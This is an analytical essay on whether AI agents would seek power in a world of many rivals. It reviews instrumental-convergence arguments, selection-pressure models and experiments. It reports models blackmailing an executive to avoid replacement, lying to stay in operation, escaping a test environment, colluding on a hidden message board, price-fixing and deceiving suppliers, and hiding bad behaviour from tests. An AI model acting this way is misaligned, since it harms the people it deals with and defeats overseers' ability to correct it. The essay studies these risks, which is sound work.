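The most useful unit to count is probably the largest group of agents that would follow the same decision against a rival. Giving each agent a legal identity would make instances easier to count, but would not show which of them belong to such a group. In ordinary trade, there could be as many groups as businesses that use agents. In a struggle for control of the most capable models, there would be only a handful of groups, because few companies make those models, and there would be fewer still if governments took charge of the companies.

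## Why agents might seek power, and what changes when there are many

The second premise is that many agents would take more power than their tasks require. If each took only what it needed, several agents of comparable strength could coexist peacefully. The usual argument for the premise is that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to gather it.

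### How almost any goal could lead to power

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected advanced systems of any design to protect themselves and acquire resources, and said these "drives" would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Developers do train models against such behaviour, so the argument concerns what happens if that training is absent or fails.

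Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
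2. Some means, such as resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those means.

Bostrom names five such means, along with conditions that would make each of them less useful:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not help |
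|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can keep working toward its goal | Another copy can do the work |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later version with a different goal would work for something else | Changing the goal would make the agent's promises more believable |
| Becoming more intelligent | The agent makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available more cheaply |
| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Developing it costs more than it gains |
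| More resources | Almost every project needs them | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to collect |

The second step requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. For example, a lottery ticket makes buying a house slightly more likely, but few people would call getting the ticket a step toward buying a house.

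### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate their reasoning, suppose an agent reaches a fork in the road. On the left path, an engineer switches the agent off. On the right path, the agent can choose one of three activities and continue it forever. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so suppose each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

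Each of the four outcomes has the same chance of being the most valuable, and three are on the right, so the right path leads to the best one three times in four. The single outcome on the left is worth 1/2 on average. On the right, the agent can choose the best of three, which is worth 3/4 on average because the chance that all three values are below some number *x* is *x*³. With *n* outcomes to choose from, the best one averages *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 for two outcomes and 9/10 for nine, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

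The right path is better only because the agent gets to choose. If the agent got one of the three activities at random instead, the right path would also be worth 1/2 on average, and it would be the better choice for only half of all possible goals.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as the average, over many possible goals, of how well it could do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

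Here *s* is the situation, V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from there, and E is the average over possible goals. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. R(*s*) is the reward for the starting situation, which the formula leaves out because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For the fork, the formula gives a power of 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right.

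The theorems don't require goals to be random. Turner and colleagues take any goal and shuffle its values among the outcomes. At the fork, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value is on the right. They prove, roughly, that if one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, it is best for at least as many of these shuffled goals as the other. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, at least for a player who cares about the long run. Since shutdown usually closes off every other option, avoiding it is better for most goals too.

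These proofs cover agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Trained systems rarely act perfectly, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply to them too. They also conjecture that farsighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, an agent that seeks power tends to take it from other agents.

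### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow challenges the fourth step of Bostrom's argument on the grounds that power may be useful to have but not worth the time, expense and risk of getting it. For example, most people could do more of what they want if they were billionaires, but few try to become one. Suppose taking the right-hand path at the fork lowers the agent's utility by 0.25. That cancels the path's average advantage, so it is now best for only about half of all possible goals.

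Gallow, a philosopher, also worked out what a perfectly rational agent with random desires would do. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. He found that in more complicated decisions, the agent leans toward actions with predictable results, keeping its desires, and having more choices later. He found no general tendency to seek resources or better technology, or even to survive. For example, suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. It would probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

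This result relies on Gallow's unrealistic assumption that how much an agent desires one outcome is independent of how much it desires any other. For example, an agent that values a thousand sales probably values a thousand and one as well, and a bigger advertising budget would help with both.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent could seek power without going far enough to cause a disaster. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states can seek power without destroying every competitor.

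Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count options. Suppose the engineers at the fork could switch the agent off in ten ways, each with a different coloured light. The left path would then have ten outcomes and the right path three, so by this count 10 goals in 13 would favour shutdown. An intelligent agent would presumably ignore the colours. In Thorstad's own example, shutdown becomes a large "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If the theorems are a good guide, developers could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If agents would instead disregard the extra options, then counting options is little help in predicting whether they would resist shutdown.

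Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the road was probably never close to becoming a person who would rob her, even though there are many ways to harm her. Similarly, he expects even imperfect training to make some values much more likely than others.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that a superintelligent AI would take over the world by default. They weaken the second premise less, because it requires only that many agents take more power than their tasks call for. A trading agent that hoards contracts would count, even if it never came close to disempowering humanity. But if agents' goals aren't random, the case for the premise has to rest on how developers train and use agents.

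*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that agents might seek power because doing so often produces results that developers reward. If developers punish only the cases they notice, a model could learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions.

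*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends Bostrom's thesis, but concludes that it is more likely to predict what agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Evenly matched rivals would seldom have such opportunities, at least on a global scale, so the thesis is less likely to predict what they do. An agent might still gain almost complete control of something smaller, such as a port or a city's housing list.

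### Limited and short-lived goals

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the milk. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so the agent has some reason to stay in operation, but only until the milk arrives.

Bostrom doubts that modest goals are always safe. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could finish the job and then keep gathering resources to recount them, because each recount would make it slightly more certain that it had made 32. This argument holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gathering the extra resources takes away nothing that matters to its goal. Even a small charge for electricity would soon outweigh the benefit of another recount.

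Companies will also want agents for work that has no natural end, such as increasing profits or defending a network. The longer such an agent runs, the more time it has to benefit from extra money or access.

An agent can also make a goal last longer by protecting it from change. Bostrom expects agents to do this, and Gallow's results partly support him. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer failing to pursue any goal it has. If so, an agent could let its developers retrain it without being irrational, though it might still resist for other reasons.

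### When different goals require the same things

An agent that designs bridges and an agent that writes advertisements both need computing power, though they have no other obvious reason to compete. If Bostrom is right that very different goals call for the same means, agents could become rivals even when their final goals don't conflict.

Suppose two agents take turns choosing from four data centres, each of which can serve only one agent. As at the fork, the centres have random values between 0 and 1. An agent with no rival would get a centre worth 4/5 on average. If the two agents have unrelated preferences, the one that chooses second still averages 3/4, because its rival has probably taken a centre other than its favourite. If they value the centres identically, the second agent averages only 3/5. Building four more centres would raise this to 7/9, almost the 4/5 it would get from the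 original four without a rival.

Stavrianos, whom Turner supervised, extended the formal definition of power to several agents. He defines each agent's power as the best result it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else's strategy stayed the same. An agent's power therefore depends partly on how well the others play.

Stavrianos proved that in games where the players divide a fixed total, their powers add up to at least that total. They add up to exactly that total only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

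Chess is a simple example, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. When two beginners play, each makes mistakes that the other could exploit, so each has the power to win. Their powers add up to 2, even though only one will win. Between two perfect players, the sum is 1, and neither can gain power unless the other loses it. Stavrianos calls this effect power-scarcity. As agents become more capable, they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit.

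The same may apply to people who deal with AI agents. A regulator can catch an agent that manipulates prices clumsily, and a customer can outwit one that negotiates badly. As agents improve, people will probably lose these advantages, which would leave them with less power even if the agents gained no new resources.

The theorem applies only when the total is fixed. Stavrianos suspects that if all the players want the same result, each could have as much power as if the others were following its wishes. Most real dealings fall between these two cases. For example, two companies whose agents compete for electricity this winter might both gain from a new power station. But growth can't remove every conflict, because only one company can win a particular contract and only one side can have a majority in parliament.

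Agents that share a goal may still hold unequal power. Li and Dennis (2024), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a team of agents only to maximise its reward can concentrate power in one member. If that member failed or turned hostile, every other agent could lose its reward. They suggest adding a limit on concentrated power to the training.

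Bostrom acknowledges that rivals of similar strength also complicate his argument. They may deter an agent from grabbing too much, but an agent that fears them has a new reason to build up reserves for defence. Competition might also favour power-seeking agents over more restrained ones, whatever their goals.

Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's post. He now thinks treating a reward function as a goal is a serious mistake, because rewards during training only adjust a system and don't specify its goals. The theorems therefore can't show what trained models will do.

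### How models have behaved under threat

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known test, each model played Alex, an agent that monitored a company's emails. Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company was adopting a more global outlook. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace Alex that day with a system that had the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

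Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after a small change to the instructions, in 12% of runs.

The researchers had deliberately removed the alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board could not be reached. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, and at the time it knew of no cases of the harmful behaviour in real use. The high rates therefore show what these models, all now old, could do under extreme pressure, but are weak evidence of how often they would have done it in an ordinary office.

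Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models more choices and more time in *ConflictBench*, a set of 150 interactive stories in which an agent acts step by step as a crisis develops. In 51 of them, the agent must risk or sacrifice itself to protect people, for example by diverting power to prevent an explosion in a way that will destroy its own system. In another 47, its task conflicts with people's welfare when resources are short, and in the remaining 52, it can deceive people to stay in operation.

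A grader based on GPT-5 then judged whether each agent had consistently put people first. The figures below are the percentages of stories in which it had, when the models received only text:

| Model | Own survival against human safety | Task against human welfare | Honesty against own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 74 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 84 | 70 | 17 |
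| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 51 | 10 |

The models usually protected people from immediate physical danger, even when that meant sacrificing their own survival. They did much worse when they could save themselves by lying and nobody seemed in immediate danger. Failures came after about five steps on average, so a single-question test would have missed many. In a further test, agents that at first made the right choice often reversed it as the pressure grew.

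GPT-5 did best overall, but it helped write the stories and the grader was based on it, which may have favoured it. It is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on the situation. When Thorstad asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. He takes this as evidence that language models understand the limits of such instructions. Yet the same model failed to put people first in more than half of the deception stories, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. Models in that test often acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before they went ahead, so a model can understand a moral limit and still cross it.

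More recent agents have gathered general-purpose resources without being given a scenario in which they were threatened. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an OpenAI security test that included tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of agents had broken out of the test environment while trying to cheat. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often because it might be useful in general, with no specific plan for using it to cheat. This behavior is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

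### Overeagerness or a lasting desire for power

An agent may take too much power because it is overeager to finish its task, or because it wants power beyond any particular task. Researchers could test which by cancelling the task and seeing whether the agent gives back the passwords it has collected, or by giving it unrelated work and seeing whether it starts collecting them again. Neither Anthropic nor Zhao and colleagues followed an agent from one task to the next in this way.

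Overeagerness explains much of what the agents did in OpenAI's test, since better internet access could help them pass. It also explains the ConflictBench stories in which an agent put its assigned task ahead of people's welfare. It is a less convincing explanation for some of Anthropic's results, because the threat of replacement alone made some models misbehave, even when researchers gave them no particular goal to defend.

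Those models may only have been acting out a dramatic story. To test this, Anthropic asked Claude to state whether it thought the situation was real. Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the role-playing explanation, but a model's stated beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour.

People who lose power to AI agents might not notice the difference at first between overeager agents and agents with a lasting desire for power. If millions of overeager agents always have another task to do, some of them will always hold more power than they should. But a principal can restrain an overeager agent by giving it a narrower task, while an agent that wants lasting power would have a reason to get around the new limits.

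## How competition could favour power-seeking agents

Power-seeking agents could become common even if very few agents sought power at first. This could happen if those few won more customers, money or computing power than the rest, leading people to run more and more copies of them. Hammond and colleagues include such selection pressures among their risk factors. This argument is about which agents last, so it doesn't depend on Bostrom's claims about what an intelligent agent would have reason to do.

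### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents meet three conditions for evolution that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- variation: agents differ in their goals, their abilities and the limits on what they may do;
- retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adjust or imitate what they already have;
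- differential fitness: some kinds of agent spread faster than others.

Nothing in the list requires genes. In one of Hendrycks's examples, users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Even a developer who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses data and designs that worked before.

Companies will also set their agents different limits. One might tell its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law, so it should do at least as well until somebody punishes it. Suppose breaking a rule earns $100 and leads to a $1,000 fine one time in twenty. The fines cost an average of $50 per violation, so the agent still gains $50 on average. A fine of more than $2,000 would remove the advantage.

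Hendrycks expects several other traits to help an agent spread, including being useful and merely seeming useful. A company will probably keep an agent it relies on for its daily operations longer than one it can easily switch off. An agent with more money and influence can also do more for its owner, which makes other people want one like it.

Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning only that it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions that kill a rival's cubs leave more offspring without needing to plan it. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense is not the same as power-seeking. An agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to make more agents like itself.

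Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already works against safety. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Later systems learned to play on their own, and language models developed abilities that nobody had planned. This history is good evidence that developers will give up some understanding of their systems for better performance, but it is weak evidence about power-seeking, since a chess program that nobody understands may still do nothing except play chess.

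The three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres and car designs among the things that meet them. Meeting the conditions guarantees that some traits will spread, but not that power-seeking will be one of them. That depends on whether agents that take more power than their tasks require do better than cautious ones.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

Suppose that the number of cautious agents grows by 10% a month and the number of grasping agents by 15%, and that there are 99 cautious agents for every grasping one. After *t* months, the ratio of grasping to cautious agents is

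(1/99) × (1.15/1.10)^*t*

The two kinds draw level when this equals 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.15/1.10), or about 103 months. That is more than eight years, but software can change much faster. If the same growth happened daily instead of monthly, it would take about 103 days.

Hendrycks bases the general argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes. If new agents exactly resemble the old ones, it takes a simple form:

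change in the average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a grasping agent and 0 for a cautious one, so its average is the share of agents that are grasping. *w* is the number of agents each agent turns into over the month, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much *w* and *z* rise together. If the grasping share is *p*, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) × 0.05. In the first month the share therefore rises only from 1% to 1.045%, and an observer could easily miss the change throughout the first year. Once the two kinds are equally common, the grasping share rises by about 1.1 percentage points a month.

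Now suppose that inspectors find and remove some of the grasping agents each month:

| Grasping agents removed each month | Their growth after removals | Time until they draw level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 103 months |
| 2.5% | 12.1% | 20 years |
| 4% | 10.4% | 105 years |
| 5% | 9.25% | Never |

Removing about 4.3% a month cancels the advantage, so even modest policing can make a great difference if it is consistent. But it works slowly. With 5% removed each month, the ratio of grasping to cautious agents takes more than eight years to halve, and the number of grasping agents keeps growing because the whole population does. If one cautious agent in a thousand also turned grasping each month, perhaps because of a careless update, the grasping share would eventually settle at about one in seven despite the inspections.

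The growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If customers trusted cautious agents more and bought them faster, the same arithmetic would favour cautious agents.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. One of them may stop to look in a shop window, but the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Critch thinks competition between companies could be such a process, and that it could end with people losing control of the world.

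In his story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts and regulators find it hard to show any harm. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. People decide to stop the companies only after becoming too dependent on them to do so, and the machines eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

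Critch's second and third versions of the scenario end the same way as the first. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose business to countries with looser ones. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system might not be enough, just as persuading one friend to skip the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. He recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving each agent strong preferences against pushing people aside.

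Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending is not evidence that real competition would end that way. The story also doesn't explain what would weaken the link between the companies and their owners. If each company's AI faithfully served the shareholders, it could produce as cheaply as its rivals and still pay the proceeds to people, who would spend some of the money on food and clean water. That link might weaken if a board that used to review its AI's decisions every week stopped because the reviews slowed the company down. Each decision might then differ only slightly from what the board would have chosen, but the differences could add up over thousands of decisions.

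In Critch's story, companies mostly receive power from people who hope to benefit, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a struggle between power-seeking agents. An agent that signs contracts on its owner's instructions is doing its job. Delegation still matters for the second premise, because an agent that already controls a company's bank account has much less left to do to gain control if it later goes beyond its task.

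### Why companies and states hand over decisions

Hendrycks expects delegation to happen gradually. At first, people carefully check what an agent produces. After months without finding a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save time. They then give the agent broader tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with the money and staff to carry them out. Each step may be sensible, and the agent does not have to deceive anyone.

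People may also hand over decisions they would rather keep. Suppose that two freight companies each earn $10 million a year while a manager approves every contract. If only one lets its AI agent sign contracts without approval, it answers customers first and earns $14 million, while the other earns $4 million. If both do it, neither is faster, and each earns $8 million because the agents occasionally sign bad contracts. Each company earns more by letting its agent sign alone, whatever the other does, so both do it and each earns $2 million a year less than before.

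States face a harsher version of this choice in wartime. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. Delegating is then the better choice unless losing control would be at least ten times as bad as defeat. If both sides delegate, neither gains an advantage, and there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control of its weapons, assuming the two risks are independent.

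*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes companies and countries as caught in this sort of race to build advanced AI, each believing it would be the best steward of the resulting power. Aguirre argues that they are mistaken, because such AI would absorb power instead of giving it to its makers.

Companies have the most reason to delegate decisions to agents when they keep the gains and others bear the damage from mistakes. In the freight example, if any company that let an agent sign alone had to pay an extra $5 million in damages, each company would do better to keep its manager.

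### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came close to testing the selection argument experimentally. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the version that most readers preferred and discarded the other. This met all three of Lewontin's conditions, though the selection was among messages, not agents. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

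Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the variant with comments:

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
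| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One sales pitch promised a "soft and flexible silicone" watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone. One post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, when the article had reported at least 78. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

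The study's best-known figures overstate how closely success and deception are linked. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The election figures combine results from two models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from one model trained in one way.

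Two results in the table complicate the link between deception and success. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Deception therefore can't fully explain why the trained models won. Most messages were honest even after training, and both models were far weaker than today's agents. Still, some form of misconduct rose in nine of El and Zou's ten comparisons, although nobody had asked for it. They measured deception and inflammatory language, not attempts to gain power.

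### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench comes closer to power-seeking, because its agents can make and break deals with their rivals. In this simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs instructed the models to do whatever it took to make money.

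In February 2026 the business magazine Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with $8,017, nearly 38% more than its closest rival. It had lied to suppliers about competing quotes, organised price-fixing cartels, exploited desperate competitors and avoided paying refunds. Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that Claude threatened rivals. Anthropic traced the misconduct to training in business skills and training in resisting hostile agents, and left out both when it trained Opus 4.8. Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, found that the new model still fixed prices, but less often, so Anderson slightly overstates the change in saying that the behaviour disappeared.

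Opus 4.8 was also a worse shopkeeper. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It paid honest suppliers roughly twice as much as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty. Anthropic separately found it somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, for example against instructions an attacker had hidden in a document.

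A company that cared only about profit would have chosen Opus 4.7, as the selection argument predicts. But Opus 4.8 lacked training in business skills as well as toughness, so its losses don't show that honesty reduced its profit. A model can evidently learn to bargain well without learning to cheat its customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer, although it did join price cartels.

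The misconduct came back in later Claude models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. This is a clearer case of power-seeking than a false quote, because the model could use control over a rival's stock repeatedly. In one run, the model ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

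TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. But it came second in an Arena round in July. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400 after breaking two agreements, while Opus 5 broke eleven and finished with about $7,000. Opus 5 had also used its position as a supplier to dictate its rivals' prices. The most ruthless agent did not win this round, though a single round is weak evidence about whether ruthlessness helps agents win.

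All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. The owner's order to do whatever it took also makes the results harder to interpret, since some of the behaviour may simply have been obedience to a bad instruction. Real shops also have repeat customers, lawyers and competitors who complain, which make cheating riskier than in a simulation scored only on money.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

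Selection could also act on groups of agents that have slipped out of their developers' control. Anderson argues that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it is more likely to get stuck and recruit others.
- Drift: if agents in a group occasionally pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals give them more reason to influence the rest, so those goals spread.
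- Selection: when developers shut groups down, the ones that survive tend to be the most secretive and persistent.

His main example is a group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, which fits the argument about formation. OpenAI cleared their hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another, which fits the argument about selection, at least regarding persistence.

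The same incident is evidence against drift because, as Anderson points out, the group's goal throughout the attack was still the unambitious one of getting the answers. He also thinks the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misconduct more than it caused it. It is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when given the same chance.

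It is also doubtful that persistence leads to ambition. A group of agents could rebuild its message board repeatedly and have no goal beyond getting the answers to a test. Persistence would lead to ambition only if lasting longer required ever more resources, or if agents with larger goals tried harder to survive. Anderson expects both effects to grow as agents become more capable and fail only at harder tasks, but one incident isn't enough to show a trend.

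He also worries about how companies will train agents to work in groups. If a company rewards each agent for its share of a joint success, agents could learn to exaggerate their own contributions and hide their work from teammates. If it trains them to compete for money, they could learn to dominate one another. In both cases, training would select for these behaviours before any customer could choose between agents.

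### People as breeders

The natural objection is that people choose which agents to keep. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame animals and getting rid of the dangerous ones, and companies can do the same with software. Nobody wants to buy an agent that takes its owner's passwords, so obedient agents should sell better than power-seeking ones. Anthropic did much what a breeder does when it found a bad trait in Opus 4.7, traced it to particular training and left that training out of the next model.

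Hendrycks replies that people have less choice than this suggests. A company that must keep up with its competitors will choose the agents that help it do so, even if its managers would choose differently under less pressure. By the time the managers notice a problem, they may depend on the agent too much to replace it. Hendrycks therefore sees little difference between natural selection and the choices companies make under competition.

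That goes too far, because buyers still have strong reasons to reject agents that harm them. Their reasons are much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A shop owner loses money if an agent steals from the till, but gains if it lies to suppliers or makes a rival dependent on its stock. Buyers' choices could therefore produce agents that are loyal to their owners and ruthless towards everyone else. The comparison with dogs is less reassuring here, because people have also bred dogs to guard and to fight.

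Breeders also have to see a trait before they can select against it. Hendrycks compares agents to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests, so that inspectors passed cars that polluted more on the road. If agents learn to behave well when they detect a test, removing the ones that fail will leave the ones that are best at hiding their behaviour. In the earlier example, grasping agents drew level within 20 years when inspectors caught 2.5% of them a month instead of 5%.

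Tests can miss bad behaviour even if an agent hides nothing. Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and less than a week later TechFeed reported that Opus 5 had broken agreements. Both could be true, because a model that is honest in most situations may still cheat when it has rivals and a bank balance to manage.

Buyers usually know even less than developers do. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%) and had no obvious way to tell when a detail was invented. Andon Labs could catch Claude lying because it could read the agent's emails and reasoning. A real shop owner would mostly see the revenue, at least until customers began to complain about their refunds.

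## When rival agents fight and when they settle

Competition may favour agents that bargain hard and cheat, but even a ruthless agent has a reason to avoid a fight, because fighting uses up money, time and equipment that the two sides could have shared. For conflict between agents to harm people on a large scale, something must stop the agents from settling. Political scientists have long asked what stops states from settling, and most of their answers also apply to AI agents.

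### Why a settlement usually beats a fight

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides lose soldiers and money in a war, and both know this in advance. However the war ends, they would have done better to agree on the same outcome at the start. A good explanation of war therefore has to show not only that a state expected to gain more than it lost, but also why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred.

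The reasoning holds for any contest that uses up resources, including a lawsuit or a price war. Suppose agents A and B both want a block of computing power worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole block with probability 0.6, B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 10 from fighting. On average, A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A does better by settling if its share is above 50, and B does better if A's share is below 70, which leaves B more than 30. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than with a fight.

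More generally, let the whole prize count as 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the harm that fighting does to A and B. Both sides then prefer a deal to a fight whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so a more destructive fight widens the range of deals that both prefer. Fearon assumes that A has some true chance of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side likes to gamble with the prize, and that they can divide it finely. He considers these assumptions fairly undemanding for states.

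Only costs that the two sides care about widen the range. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but agents could easily be in the leaders' position. If half the cost of the fight fell on customers whose services stopped working, and neither agent cared about those customers, each agent would count a cost of only 5, and the range would shrink to between 55 and 65. If the whole cost fell on people they didn't care about, the agents would gain nothing by settling.

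### Hidden strength and bluffing

The range can also disappear when both sides are overconfident. If A and B each believe they would win 80% of the time, each expects 70 from a fight, and nobody can divide 100 so that both get 70.

Fearon argues that two sides can end up fighting because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Without that reason, they could resolve a disagreement by comparing what they know. But a weak side gets a better deal if it seems strong, so the other side discounts what it hears. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight, and almost all historians who have studied the case think the Japanese would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and if the Japanese had explained how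 they planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

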